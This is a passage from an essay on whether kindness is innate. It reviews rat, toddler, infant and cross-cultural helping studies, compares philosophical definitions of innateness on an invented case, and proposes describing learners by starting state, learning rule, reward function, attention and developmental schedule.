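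The evidence for this is still limited. Groups of eight are too small to detect anything but a very large difference. Ruzal and colleagues also counted a rat as an opener if it opened the door in a third of the sessions, on any days, a different standard from the one used in 2014. In the first of their two experiments, rats with a hooded stranger did not open the door significantly faster or more often over the days, while those with a cagemate did. None of their rats grew up with another strain. Fostering rats with another strain and then testing them with the divider in place would show whether early company affects whom they help or only whom they are willing to meet.

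Age also matters. Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022), in *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, used the original arena without a divider. Of 8 white rats about a month old, 6 regularly freed unfamiliar rats of a hooded strain, while none of 16 adults did. The young rats could tell the strains apart, since they play-fought with cagemates after releasing them but mostly sniffed the strangers.

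Only 4 of 13 adolescent rats freed their own cagemates, a lower proportion than freed strangers, although with so few animals the difference may be due to chance. Breton and colleagues think that the adolescents wanted to free their cagemates but were worse at learning how. They also accept that curiosity about an unfamiliar animal could explain why other adolescents opened the door for strangers. In any case, the adolescents had no more experience of hooded rats than the adults had, so the effect of unfamiliarity seems to depend on a rat's age, which the word "learned" would also fail to convey.

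### Toddlers who help strangers

In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published the experiments that people most often cite as evidence that kindness is innate. They tested 24 children aged 18 months. In one task a man hanging up washing dropped a clothes peg and reached for it without success. In another he tried to put a pile of magazines into a cupboard but bumped into its closed doors. For comparison, they included versions in which he had no problem, for example because he had thrown the peg down on purpose.

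Of the 24 children, 22 helped the experimenter at least once. They usually helped within ten seconds, before he had looked at them or mentioned the problem, and he didn't thank or reward them. They helped more when he needed it than when he didn't. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* notes that later work found the same kind of helping at 14 months, and that laboratory chimpanzees helped people in some similar tasks but not in others.

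These experiments vary whether the adult needs help and measure helping behaviour. They show that an 18-month-old can recognise when someone outside the family hasn't achieved a simple aim, and can help. They don't vary what happens to the child in the 18 months before the test.

In a later experiment, the same two researchers gave some 20-month-olds a small toy each time they helped, and gave others praise or nothing. Once the toys stopped, the children who had received them helped less than the others. This suggests that the children had not been helping only for what they could get. But an experimenter gave the toys over a short session, so we can't infer from this what a year of smiles and thanks at home may have done.

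Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello tried to measure the motive in 2012. Pupils widen when a person is aroused, so the researchers measured the pupils of two-year-olds watching an adult in need of help. The children's pupils narrowed again whether they or someone else helped the adult, but stayed wider when nobody did. The children therefore seem to have wanted the adult to get help, without caring much who gave it. This is better evidence of concern than the act of helping is by itself. However, a child may also find it unsettling to watch someone fail to finish a task, much as the free rat may find it unpleasant to be near a trapped one.

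### Two readings of the toddlers

In *Why We Cooperate* (2009), Tomasello draws the nativist conclusion that children are naturally disposed to help. He gives several reasons. Children help before most parents seriously expect them to. Rewards and encouragement don't seem to make them help more. Chimpanzees help too, so human culture can't be the only source. Children also start helping at about the same age in societies where adults interfere less in their development. He thinks that children start out broadly helpful and become choosier as they learn whom they can trust and what their group expects.

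The psychologist Jeremy Carpendale and his colleagues argue that concern for others grows out of everyday exchanges between babies and the people who look after them, and need not be present beforehand in any form. A baby who reaches for a spoon gets it, later hands it back, and finds that adults enjoy this. By 18 months she has done such things hundreds of times. In 2015, Carpendale, Viktoria Kettner and Kylie Audet asked whether toddlers who "help" are interested in another person's welfare or only in joining what that person is doing. Long before this debate, Harriet Rheingold had watched children between 18 and 30 months old in a laboratory furnished like a home. They eagerly joined in with sweeping, folding and tidying, even though the adults could manage alone.

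In Warneken and Tomasello's comparison tasks, toddlers picked up the peg less often when the man threw it down on purpose than when he dropped it by accident. This suggests that they weren't picking it up merely because they like pegs or like handing things to people, and that they probably understand what others are trying to do. It is weaker evidence about their motive, because a child could follow what the man is trying to do and enjoy taking part without caring whether he is better off.

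### What encouragement changes

The two readings lead to different expectations about encouragement. If children first help because of what adults do with them, encouragement should affect how much very young children help. Audun Dahl and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 69 infants between 13 and 18 months old. Half of the infants received encouragement and praise during simple helping tasks, and the other half did not.

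Among infants younger than 15 months, those who received encouragement helped twice as often as those who didn't, and they still helped more in several later trials after the encouragement stopped. Older infants helped about equally often with or without it. An experiment that tested only 18-month-olds would therefore have found no effect, even though encouragement may have helped the same children start helping a few months earlier.

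This weakens Tomasello's argument that encouragement makes no difference, but it does not show that encouragement creates the wish to help. A 13-month-old may already want to please the adult or see her succeed, but not understand that she wants the ball back until she asks, "Can you give it to me?" The experiment varied encouragement and measured helping, so the result could mean either that encouragement made children want to help or that it helped them understand what the adult wanted.

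Outside the laboratory, families differ in how they ask for help. *Helping Infants to Help* (Vreden, Köster and colleagues, 2026) followed 273 infants in rural Uganda, a Ugandan city and the north of England. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother had three minutes to get her child to put a cup, a toy shovel and a sieve into a box without touching the objects herself. Ugandan mothers tended to ask firmly and keep asking, while British mothers explained and pleaded more. At 16 and again at 22 months, the researchers tested whether the child would hand an experimenter something the experimenter couldn't reach, without being asked.

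Infants whose mothers asked more insistently helped more in both kinds of task. Infants in rural Uganda helped the experimenter more than British infants did, but British infants complied more with their mothers' requests. So a ranking of societies by how helpful their children are would depend on the task.

The study didn't assign mothers to a style of asking, so some may have been more insistent because their children usually respond. Parents also pass on genes as well as habits, and twin studies can't neatly separate genetic influence from upbringing. But the results do count against Chen and colleagues' assumption that studying infants excludes cultural influence because infants, like rodents, have no strict cultural rules. Vreden and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than 85 per cent of mothers in Uganda expected their 18-month-olds to help, compared with 35 per cent of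 English mothers. Tomasello's claim that children help before their parents expect it may therefore fit Durham better than a farming village where small children have chores.

### Babies who watch others help

A few months after birth, babies may prefer people who help to people who don't, though they can't yet say that people ought to help. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported such a preference in 2007. They showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. The babies could then reach for either character on a tray. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

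Other researchers objected that babies may have liked the way the climber bounced when it reached the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this explanation against her own by changing where the climber looked. Babies favoured the helper when the climber looked toward the top of the hill, and the bouncing did not account for their choices. In her view, babies needed this gaze cue to recognise what the climber was trying to do.

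Most attempts to repeat the original finding have failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone got detailed advice from Hamlin for their study, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), and used animated films of the events. Half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that pool their results, then carried out the largest test. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Among those who saw the climber, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. Others saw one character push a lifeless object up the hill and another push it down, and 55.85 per cent of these infants chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. The network's report, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, concludes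 that the preference is weaker than the 2007 study suggested, develops later or does not exist.

A preference that develops later would not explain why Schlingloff and colleagues found none at about 15 months. A weaker preference, or one that appears only under certain conditions, fits the results better. In 2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported a successful replication, using a story about a ball instead of a hill and measuring where babies looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, and the ball story may produce a larger effect. But because both the story and the measure changed, this result can't show that babies reach for the helper after watching the hill story.

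Even a very reliable preference would show only that babies evaluate helpers early in life. It would be weak evidence for innateness, because the experiments vary what the characters do, not how the babies live. Liking a helper also differs from thinking that one ought to help, since people can admire a volunteer without feeling obliged to volunteer themselves.

### Sharing at a cost

A toddler gives up almost nothing by picking up a clothes peg. In a study published in 2013, Bailey House and colleagues looked at kindness that requires giving something up. They studied 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults from six societies, including city-dwellers in Los Angeles, Aka foragers in central Africa and villagers on a Fijian island. In one game, a child could take one reward and give one to another child, or keep two and give none. In an easier game, the child got one reward either way and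 only chose whether the other child got one too.

When children could give without losing a reward, they did so more often as they grew older in all six societies, and the societies differed little. When giving meant losing a reward, young children's choices were also similar across societies, and generosity fell as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged as children's choices moved toward those of local adults, who were much more generous in some societies than in others.

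This research compares how children in different societies help people outside their family when helping means giving something up. The children were not randomly assigned to these societies, which also differ in wealth, schooling and how much a small reward is worth. But if those differences directly determined how generous children were, we would expect generosity to vary between societies at age four as well as at twelve. A divergence in middle childhood suggests that children of that age start to adopt local standards of sharing.

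In a 2020 study, House and colleagues tested this in eight societies by varying what children heard about the right way to play. Some heard that an adult approved of sharing, others that an adult approved of keeping both rewards. Children became more responsive to such statements in middle childhood, at about the age when costly sharing diverged between societies, and this development was similar across the eight societies. Adults' own choices also correlated with what people in their society considered right.

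As with the rats, the pattern varied between groups. Children in different societies came to share different amounts, at least partly because local standards differed. But children in all these societies seemed to become ready to adopt a local standard at about the same age. A nativist can cite this shared timing, while a developmentalist can reply that all these children had already spent years among adults who corrected them. We can't decide between these views from House and colleagues' data, because every group of children in the study grew up with people telling them what was right.

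## Narrower definitions of "innate", tested on kindness

One way to keep the word "innate" is to agree on one exact meaning for it. Mameli and Bateson found problems with all 26 definitions they surveyed, but philosophers have continued to defend and propose others. Testing six of the best-developed definitions on a single invented case shows how much they differ.

### A girl who helps only some people

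In a hypothetical coastal community, some children grow up in fishing families and others in farming families. Every child who is looked after comes to help people in trouble, but only the kind of people she lived with when she was small. A girl from a fishing family will wade into the sea to free a stranger's fishing net but walk past a farmer whose cart has overturned. If farmers had adopted her at birth, she would have helped the farmer instead.

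Suppose Carpendale and his colleagues are right about how helping begins, and the girl learned to help through thousands of small exchanges with her caregivers. Suppose also that natural selection favoured children who took eagerly to such exchanges and helped only the sort of people around them, who were usually relatives.

Nobody knows whether real children develop like this, though the fostered rats are a fairly close parallel, since their companions affected which strangers they freed. In an invented case, all the facts are settled in advance, so if two definitions give different answers about the girl, the difference must come from the definitions.

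### Traits that develop in almost any environment

A simple definition is that a trait is innate if it develops in all normal environments. The philosopher Stephen Stich suggested this in 1975 and gave a counterexample. Everyone comes to believe that water quenches thirst, but people learn this by drinking.

Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, tried to improve on such definitions with an idea from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who pictured development as a ball rolling down a slope cut by valleys. If the valley is deep, a shove won't knock the ball into the next one. Waddington called development canalized when it reaches the same end state despite differences in its starting point and in what happens along the way. For Ariew, a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalized. Limbs are highly innate because they grow in all but the harshest conditions, whereas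 knowledge of French requires very particular experiences and so is not.

Waddington also showed that selection can make a trait canalized. When he exposed fruit fly embryos to ether, some grew a second thorax, the middle section of the body. He bred from flies with this capacity for about twenty generations, until some of their descendants grew a second thorax without any ether. Helping could in principle have evolved in a similar way, if our ancestors helped others only after a particular kind of upbringing and selection then produced descendants who help after almost any.

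By this definition, the girl's helping is highly innate, because she would have helped somebody whatever kind of family raised her, but her preference for fishing people is not, because a different family would have changed it.

In 2008 Griffiths and Edouard Machery objected that no trait has a single degree of canalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their example of the brown-headed cowbird and the song sparrow. Hearing other males sing has relatively little effect on a male cowbird's song but a large effect on a song sparrow's, so the cowbird's song looks more innate. But females' responses during courtship affect a male cowbird's song more than they affect the songs of most sparrows, which makes the cowbird's song look less innate. We can rank the two species on either factor, but we have no principled way to combine the rankings.

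Adoption by farmers wouldn't stop the girl from helping people, but a childhood without care might, so whether her helping is canalized also depends on which change we consider. Her helping may depend on experiences as hard to guess as the chicks' sight of their own toes. A trait can therefore seem canalized only because researchers haven't tested the experiences that affect it.

Mallon and Weinberg (2006), in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, argue that Ariew's definition counts as innate some traits that people plainly acquire. For example, almost everyone believes that water is wet and carries a certain gut bacterium picked up from food and water. Ariew could reply that a person who drank only orange juice would never form the belief, but such people are so rare that this would make the belief only slightly less innate. And if we count environments that strange, we must also count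 those containing thalidomide, which would make having ten fingers less innate too.

Mallon and Weinberg therefore add a condition about how the trait develops. They call a developmental process open if it can produce many traits depending on the environment, and closed if it can produce only a few. General learning is open, since it can give a person indefinitely many beliefs. The process that lays out the body is closed, since an extreme environment may prevent an arm from growing but will hardly ever make it grow in the wrong place. A trait is innate to the extent that it would develop across normal environments and its immediate cause is a closed process.

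By this definition, the girl's helping is not innate, because she learned it. Her preference for people who fish is not innate either, since she would not have developed it in a farming family.

It is hard to say what counts as one process. If we could define a process as narrowly as "whatever gave a person the belief that water is wet and nothing else", it would be closed, and every trait would count as innate. If we could instead lump together everything that has happened to the person since conception, the process would be open, and no trait would be innate. Mallon and Weinberg answer that we should identify processes by their evolved function or physical mechanism, not by the traits they produce. They accept that if science turns out to have no respectable notion of a process, we will have to give up the concept of innateness too.

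This answer is reasonable, but it leaves the girl's case unsettled until someone studies how she learned to help. If she learned it the same way she learned the names of fish, the process was open. If babies have a separate mechanism that turns exchanges with adults into helpfulness and does nothing else, the process was closed, and her helping would be innate even though she learned it.

Another objection is less persuasive. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way* (2018), argue that human eye colour is highly innate even though the process behind it has many outcomes. But Mallon and Weinberg count a process as open only if it produces different traits in different environments, and eye colour varies mainly because people's genes vary.

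### The poverty of the stimulus

Other philosophers start from the idea that an innate capacity is one that a person couldn't have learned from the evidence available. Noam Chomsky made this idea central to the study of language with what is now called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus:

1. The speech that children hear does not contain enough evidence to settle which sentences are grammatical in their language.
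2. Children nevertheless come to know which sentences are grammatical.
3. So children must already have some knowledge of grammar that makes up for the missing evidence.

Philosophers have reasoned this way since Plato, who described Socrates leading an enslaved boy to a result in geometry by asking him questions. If the boy ended up knowing more than he could have learned from the questions, some of that knowledge must have come from himself.

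*Should we eliminate the innate?* (Khalidi, 2009) bases a definition on this argument. A mental capacity is innate to the extent that experience tends to trigger it, meaning that the experience supplies less information than the capacity contains. The belief that water is wet is not innate by this definition, however widespread it is, because anyone who touches water gets all the evidence needed. Conversely, a capacity can be innate even if its trigger is so rare that few people develop it.

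Khalidi illustrates the definition with canaries. Researchers raised young canaries on computer-generated songs that broke the rules of canary song. The birds copied these songs accurately, but switched to normal adult song when their testosterone rose at adolescence. Testosterone contains no information about how canaries sing, so the capacity for normal song is innate, even though young canaries usually have adults to teach them.

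Khalidi uses the same point against Griffiths and Machery, who say that nobody has the evidence to rule out that children's moral sense depends on some experience researchers haven't thought of. He replies that the moral sense would still be innate if that experience carried no relevant information. His reply works well for birdsong, because a hormone is easy to tell apart from a tune. It is harder to apply to kindness. When a father picks up his crying daughter, the warmth and calm might trigger kindness in her, but he also shows her what it is like when one person helps another, and she might learn kindness from that.

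The girl on the coast had plenty of experience of people helping one another, so by Khalidi's definition her helping is innate only to a small degree. Her experience may explain less about whom she helps. By the age of five she may have known thirty fishing people well, which is compatible with helping only those thirty, anyone who fishes, or everyone. If nobody told or showed her which to choose, her experience doesn't explain why she helps strangers who fish but no other strangers. The white rats that freed hooded strangers after living with one hooded rat also went beyond their experience. So by Khalidi's definition the range of her help is more innate than the helping itself, while by Ariew's it is less innate.

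One might object that all learning goes beyond the evidence. A boy who burns his hand on one stove is careful around other stoves, so his caution would be partly innate too. Khalidi can accept this, because he treats innateness as a matter of degree, but he admits that nobody can measure the degree exactly. His definition also covers only cognitive capacities, so it can apply to the girl's ability to recognise that someone is in trouble. It is doubtful that it can apply to her caring about that person, because to care is to want something, and it isn't clear how experience could contain more or less information than a want.

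### What psychology cannot explain

Richard Samuels proposes that a mental structure is innate if even a complete science of psychology could not explain how a person acquired it, and if the person would acquire it in the normal course of development. Neurobiology or some other science might still explain it. The second condition excludes cases such as Jerry Fodor's imaginary pill that gives whoever swallows it a knowledge of Latin. Psychology couldn't explain how the pill works, but nobody would call the knowledge innate.

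By this definition, whatever psychology can explain about the girl's helping is not innate. Exchanges with adults taught her to help, and she became familiar with fishing people by living with them. Her initial eagerness for those exchanges might be innate, if psychology has no explanation for it.

Mallon and Weinberg object that this makes innateness depend on explanations instead of on the organism. To fix this, they propose that an innate structure is one that no psychological process produced. But it is unclear which processes count as psychological. Samuels places hormonal processes outside psychology. Suppose that carrying babies a lot lowers their stress hormones, and that this makes them more concerned about others when they grow up. If carrying is a normal part of childhood, the concern could count as innate, even though it would depend on what parents did.

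Samuels could reply that psychology has a natural boundary that scientists haven't found yet, much as people could talk about water before anyone knew its chemical composition. Mallon and Weinberg think this unlikely because the mind seems to use several quite different kinds of mechanism. Even if the boundary exists, we couldn't use the definition to settle hard cases like the carried babies until we found that boundary.

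### What is inside the organism at the start

Northcott and Piccinini define "innate" without having to settle what counts as learning. They start with everything inside an organism's boundaries when it originates, which is at conception for animals that reproduce sexually. This includes the genes and the rest of the fertilised egg, but not genes that an engineer inserts later. They call these starting factors innate, and any later trait is innate to the degree that these factors, rather than the environment, cause it.

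To measure the contribution of the starting factors, they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let *T* be the trait, *I* the starting factors and *E* the environment, and let *I*\* be the starting factors chosen for comparison. The contribution of *I* is

*T*(*I*, *E*) − *T*(*I*\*, *E*).

If a 2-metre-tall man would have been 1.8 metres tall with his friend's starting factors, his own contributed 0.2 metres relative to his friend's. If he would have been 1.9 metres tall with less protein, his diet contributed 0.1 metres relative to the poorer diet. These contributions don't add up to his height, and Northcott and Piccinini don't expect them to, so they avoid the mistake that Lewontin criticised.

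Northcott and Piccinini's answer about the girl depends on the comparison. A kitten raised in the same house would not free a stranger's net, so compared with the kitten, her helping is innate. Compared with a child who had no care, it may be largely acquired. Her preference for fishing people is acquired if we compare her with the same girl raised by farmers. They treat cowbirds the same way. A male innately sings a cowbird's song rather than another species', but he acquires his regional dialect, because it depends on the local females.

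Critics can object that the same helping is then both innate and acquired. Northcott and Piccinini accept this and say the same is true of causes in general, because a cause makes a difference only relative to some alternative. In *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution*, a short online defence of the account, Piccinini argues that the distinction is useful because we can use it to decide where and when to intervene to change a trait.

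They also think the context usually makes the comparison clear. It often does in medicine, but less often in discussions of kindness. A parent choosing a nursery wants to know what difference upbringing makes, while someone who wonders whether a machine would be kind wants to compare different sorts of mind. Both may ask whether kindness is innate, and the correct answer for one could mislead the other.

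### Inherited information

The last definition goes back to Lorenz. *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* (Browne, 2005) explains that Lorenz could not easily give up innateness because his evolutionary understanding of behaviour depended on it. In 1965 he stopped calling whole traits innate but kept the word for some of the information that makes a trait suit its environment.

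Calluses show what Lorenz meant. A woman who works with a spade grows calluses where the handle rubs, so the information about where she needs them comes from the rubbing itself. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their legs will press on the ground. They can't have learned these places from experience, so Lorenz inferred that the information must be in their genes. Natural selection put it there by a kind of trial and error over many generations. A trait is innate to the extent that inherited information of this kind explains why it suits the environment.

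Lorenz still believed that raising an animal in isolation could reveal such information, but only if the animal then behaved normally. *How not to identify innate behaviors* quotes him accepting that an animal may fail the test because it lacked "building stones" for its development, or the situation that normally triggers the behaviour.

By Lorenz's definition, the girl's disposition is partly innate. She is eager for exchanges with adults and tends to keep her help for people like her companions. These traits suited an environment in which companions were usually relatives, and the information about that environment came from selection. But she learned from experience that her companions were fishing people. If helping had been a by-product of something else, such as general intelligence, it would have contained no adaptive information of its own, and we couldn't use the definition to decide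 whether it was innate.

But ancestors may pass on adaptive information by routes other than genes, as Griffiths and Gray argued about the aphids' bacteria. Culture may be another such route. Suppose villages that feed travellers survive droughts better because travellers later feed them. A child who learns the custom from her grandparents' conversation, not from her genes, still benefits from earlier villagers' experience.

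*Innateness as genetic adaptation* (Cofnas, 2017) revises Lorenz's account in light of such possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cofnas counts a trait as innate if it is adaptive because of information in the genes, and those genes evolved to produce that fit between the organism and its environment. The village custom would then not be innate. This definition is clearer, but it limits what we can infer. Calling kindness innate would tell us something about natural selection, but not whether children have to learn to be kind or whether a bad upbringing could prevent it.

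### Six answers about the same girl

| Definition | Is it innate that she helps anyone? | Is it innate that she helps fishing people but not farmers? |
|---|---|---|
| Canalization | Yes, if the change is from one kind of family to another | No |
| Closed process | No, if she learned through general learning | No |
| Triggering | Only slightly | Partly, because she goes beyond her experience |
| Beyond psychological explanation | No | No |
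| Causes present at the origin | Yes compared with a kitten, less so compared with a neglected child | No, compared with the same girl raised by farmers |
| Inherited adaptive information | Partly | Partly, because the limit is inherited but the knowledge of who her companions are is not |

The disagreement over whether it is innate that she helps at all is more serious, because that is what most people mean when they ask about kindness. The definitions classify this trait differently, so two researchers could agree on every fact about the girl's life and ancestry and still give opposite answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that philosophers who have recently proposed such definitions rarely cite one another, and it raises the question of whether their proposals even classify the same traits as innate.

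### Proposals to drop the word

Griffiths, Mameli and Bateson, and the philosopher Stefan Linquist recommend that scientists stop using the distinction between innate and acquired traits. They would like "innate" to survive as an everyday expression like "in the blood", which people still use without expecting biologists to investigate it. They object that the word is ambiguous, that it is linked to a mistaken belief in hidden inner natures, and that it discourages research. Griffiths and Machery say that a researcher who believes a trait is innate checks the obvious environmental causes and then stops looking.

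Khalidi doubts that the concept has this effect. Some psychologists who think infants have innate knowledge of physical objects still vary what infants see, and have found, for example, that infants can notice certain impossible events at a younger age than usual if researchers first draw their attention to the relevant feature. But research on helping gives the critics some support. A researcher who accepted Tomasello's view that encouragement makes no difference would have had less reason to test the younger infants in whom Dahl and his colleagues found an effect.

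Fiona Cowie defends concepts that are confused but useful, and cites research on language as evidence that the idea of innateness has been productive. Her defence also needs some caution, because a concept can produce a lot of research without being sound. Between 1900 and 1920, psychologists in the United States and England published more than 600 books and articles on instincts, and their lists of human instincts ranged from two entries to 110. Researchers now cite little of that work.

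As a compromise, Elizabeth O'Neill suggested in 2014 that scientists could keep the word "innate" if they always named the environments in which the trait does or does not develop in the same way. A researcher would then say that the girl's helping is innate with respect to being raised by fishing or farming families. This answers the objection about cowbirds and sparrows, because the researcher no longer claims that a trait has one overall degree of innateness. But Bateson's advice was to "say what you mean", and once the researcher has named the environments, it isn't clear what the word "innate" adds.

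Northcott and Piccinini reply that general words can be useful because they leave out details. Doctors call many injuries fatal, although these kill in different ways and some would not kill a patient who got treatment. Immunologists distinguish without confusion between an innate immune system, which defends against infections in general, and an acquired one, which adapts to particular infections the body has met.

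These are good examples of a word being useful to people who already agree on the comparison. Parents, psychologists and philosophers who discuss kindness often have different comparisons in mind, so for them naming the comparison matters more than keeping the word. They can safely use a graded notion of innateness only after they have named the comparison.

### Which questions about kindness have answers

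With O'Neill's requirement added, canalization leads to a question that researchers can answer. Does changing one named feature of children's early surroundings, while keeping the others the same, change whether they help or whom they help? Northcott and Piccinini's definition leads to the same question when the comparison is between environments. The rat experiments addressed a version of it by changing the animals' companions, though it is harder to study in children. The answer can differ from one feature to another without contradiction. Living among farmers might change whom a girl helps but not whether she helps, while neglect might change both.

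Khalidi's definition raises the question of what a child would have to see or hear to learn that a stranger needs help, or that people of a certain sort should be helped, and whether she has. Researchers could investigate this by recording what small children experience at home, although they would still have to decide how much information a father's comforting contains.

The other definitions are harder to use at present. To apply Mallon and Weinberg's, we need to know whether a child's helpfulness comes from one process or several. Samuels's requires agreement on the boundary of psychology, and Lorenz's requires evidence about why helping spread among our distant ancestors.

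## What is specified before experience

If a farming family adopted the girl on the coast, she would help different people. Raising a kitten in her place would change more, because a kitten wouldn't free anyone's net, whatever family it lived with. The girl and the kitten already differed when their lives in that house began. A question about such differences could replace "Is kindness innate?" Which features of a learner are already fixed when a stated body of experience begins, and how would a given part of its kindness change if one of those features were different and everything else stayed the same?

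### Describing a learner

Five features cover most of what could differ:

- The starting state is whatever the learner can already do, expect or want. A newborn baby can suck, and likes sweet tastes better than bitter ones.
- The learning rule determines how an event changes the learner. After one bite, a child might become wary of that dog or of all dogs.
- The reward function scores outcomes and so decides which behaviour grows stronger.
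- Biases of attention affect which events the learner learns from. A baby who looks at faces more than at curtains will learn more about faces.
- The schedule of development sets when the other features change, as puberty changes what people find attractive.

Write *S*, *L*, *R*, *A* and *D* for these features, *X* for the learner's experience, and *K* for one part of its kindness later on. Then

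*K* = *F*(*S*, *L*, *R*, *A*, *D*, *X*),

which means only that *K* depends on all six. If *K* is something we can count, such as how often a child helps strangers, the difference that her reward function makes is

*F*(*S*, *L*, *R*, *A*, *D*, *X*) − *F*(*S*, *L*, *R*\*, *A*, *D*, *X*),

where *R*\* is the reward function chosen for comparison. Northcott and Piccinini make the same kind of comparison, but with everything inside the organism at its origin taken together. Changing one feature at a time can show which of them matters. As with Lewontin's two men building a wall, the differences need not add up to *K*.

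*X* is hard to hold fixed because a baby who smiles more gets more smiles back, so a change in her reward function would soon change her experience too. A researcher has to decide whether the two babies should have the same household or the same events in their lives. The household is usually the better choice, since parents can choose how to run one but can't control everything that happens in it.

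Suppose two copies of one girl grow up in the same household with different reward functions. The first is pleased when other people's troubles end, and the second is pleased only when people thank her. Both girls fetch their grandmother's glasses while she still thanks everyone. When she becomes too forgetful to thank anyone, the second girl stops. Their reward functions gave them different motives from the start, but the difference took years to show in their behaviour.

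A third copy has the first girl's rewards, but faces don't draw her attention. She feels sorry for people when she notices their trouble, but she rarely does. A fourth has a learning rule that generalises less, so she comes to care about her cousins but not about the children next door. A fifth can get used to new kinds of people only until she is three. Her family moves to a port when she is six, and she stays cool towards the foreigners her sisters make friends with. A sixth doesn't care what adults think of her. She helps as much as the first girl but never adopts the household's belief that people ought to help.

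### "Organized in advance of experience"

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus gives a similar formula, in which cognition is a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have no innate formats or knowledge, and only a minimal algorithm, such as a procedure for adjusting itself after a reward. It would still need that algorithm because every learner has to generalise from its experience somehow. Marcus's formula has no separate place for rewards, which is reasonable in a theory of how we come to know things, but a theory of how we come to care about people needs to include them.

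Marcus was writing about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. DeepMind, which built it, reported that it had started from a blank slate. Marcus pointed out that the programmers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board and a procedure for searching possible moves. They had also built in a way of using the symmetries of a Go board, which they left out of the version that played chess, a game without those symmetries. So the program learned without human examples, but it depended heavily on what was in place before its first game. Marcus suspected that an earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games, which had less built in, would have failed at Go, but he reported no test of this.

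In a 2004 book, Marcus compared the mind to a text that nature drafts and experience revises. He used "built-in" to mean "organized in advance of experience" rather than unchangeable.

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph applied this idea to morality. In *Intuitive ethics* (2004), they had described the nativist view as the claim that all children raised in a reasonable environment will develop ideas such as fairness and harm, even if adults don't teach them. In a later essay, available in Spanish as *La mente moral* (2022), they called morality partly innate, meaning only that it is organised to some extent before experience. The earlier claim predicts which ideas nearly all children will develop, while the later one is only about what children start with and allows that those who start alike could end up very different.

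*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) uses the newer definition. It proposes at least five innate foundations of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care is the closest to kindness. The paper compares the foundations to the tongue's few kinds of taste receptor, which every cuisine has to work with.

In an experiment that Susan Mineka and Michael Cook published in 1988, young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to a plastic snake. After one viewing, they were afraid of the snake too. Other monkeys saw an adult react the same way to plastic flowers and did not become afraid of flowers. The videos differed only in the object, so something about the young monkeys must have made fear of the snake easier to learn. They may have paid more attention to the snake, been slightly wary of it already,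 or had a learning rule that connects fear with some shapes more readily than with others. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities. It also shows only what was in place before the video, not before all experience, since the monkeys had already lived for some time.

Graham and colleagues suspect that morality works the same way. They think it is probably easy to teach children by example to want revenge, and much harder to teach them to love their enemies. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that gave children equally good examples of both.

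The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland criticised the theory in 2011. They regarded claims about innateness as hand-waving without support from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology. Graham and colleagues accept the test from developmental psychology but deny that they must name genes or brain circuits. They wrote that nobody could find a set of genes that explained even 5 per cent of the variation in height, so it was unreasonable to demand the genes for loyalty.

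That comparison is out of date, because in 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues reported variants that together explain about 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. But finding similar variants for loyalty wouldn't have settled whether loyalty is innate, because genes that explain differences between people needn't explain what people have in common. The evidence from infants has also weakened. Graham and colleagues cite the 2007 finding that babies prefer helpers as one of many nativist results, but the much larger ManyBabies study did not find that preference.

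The critics also complained that the theory was vague about what is innate, and Graham and colleagues partly agreed. If the "first draft" includes care, that could mean that infants find it rewarding to see someone comforted, tend to look at people who cry, or expect others to help. These traits would lead to different adults under different upbringings, so anyone who claims care is innate has to choose among them.

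Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate*, takes the opposite view, that morality is a by-product of faculties that evolved for other purposes. If he is right, nothing specifically moral is set before experience, but those faculties must still have some initial state. We can ask what features they need before experience without first agreeing on what those features evolved to do.

Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis put the wider dispute between rationalists and empiricists in similar terms in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024). They use the term "acquisition base" for the unlearned psychological structures from which all learning starts. Both sides need an acquisition base, but they disagree about how much it contains and whether any of it is specific to subjects such as number or other minds.

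In *Innateness in Mind*, a recent survey, Carruthers uses "innate" to mean "unlearned" and warns that this doesn't mean unalterable. Some innate features are only defaults. People start out disliking bitter tastes, for example, but many come to enjoy coffee. Others are lasting biases that we can overrule with effort, and still others are systems for learning about a particular subject. Carruthers concludes that human nature is best thought of as making culture possible.

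Carruthers decides what is unlearned by combining three kinds of evidence: that the trait is probably an adaptation, that it develops in people everywhere, and that it appears early. Griffiths had argued that people confuse innateness with properties much like these. Carruthers treats them as evidence of innateness, which is legitimate as long as no better explanation is available. There may be no better explanation for knowledge of solid objects, but there usually is one for kindness, because babies everywhere receive care from birth and could learn kindness from it.

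### A rule for choosing whom to help

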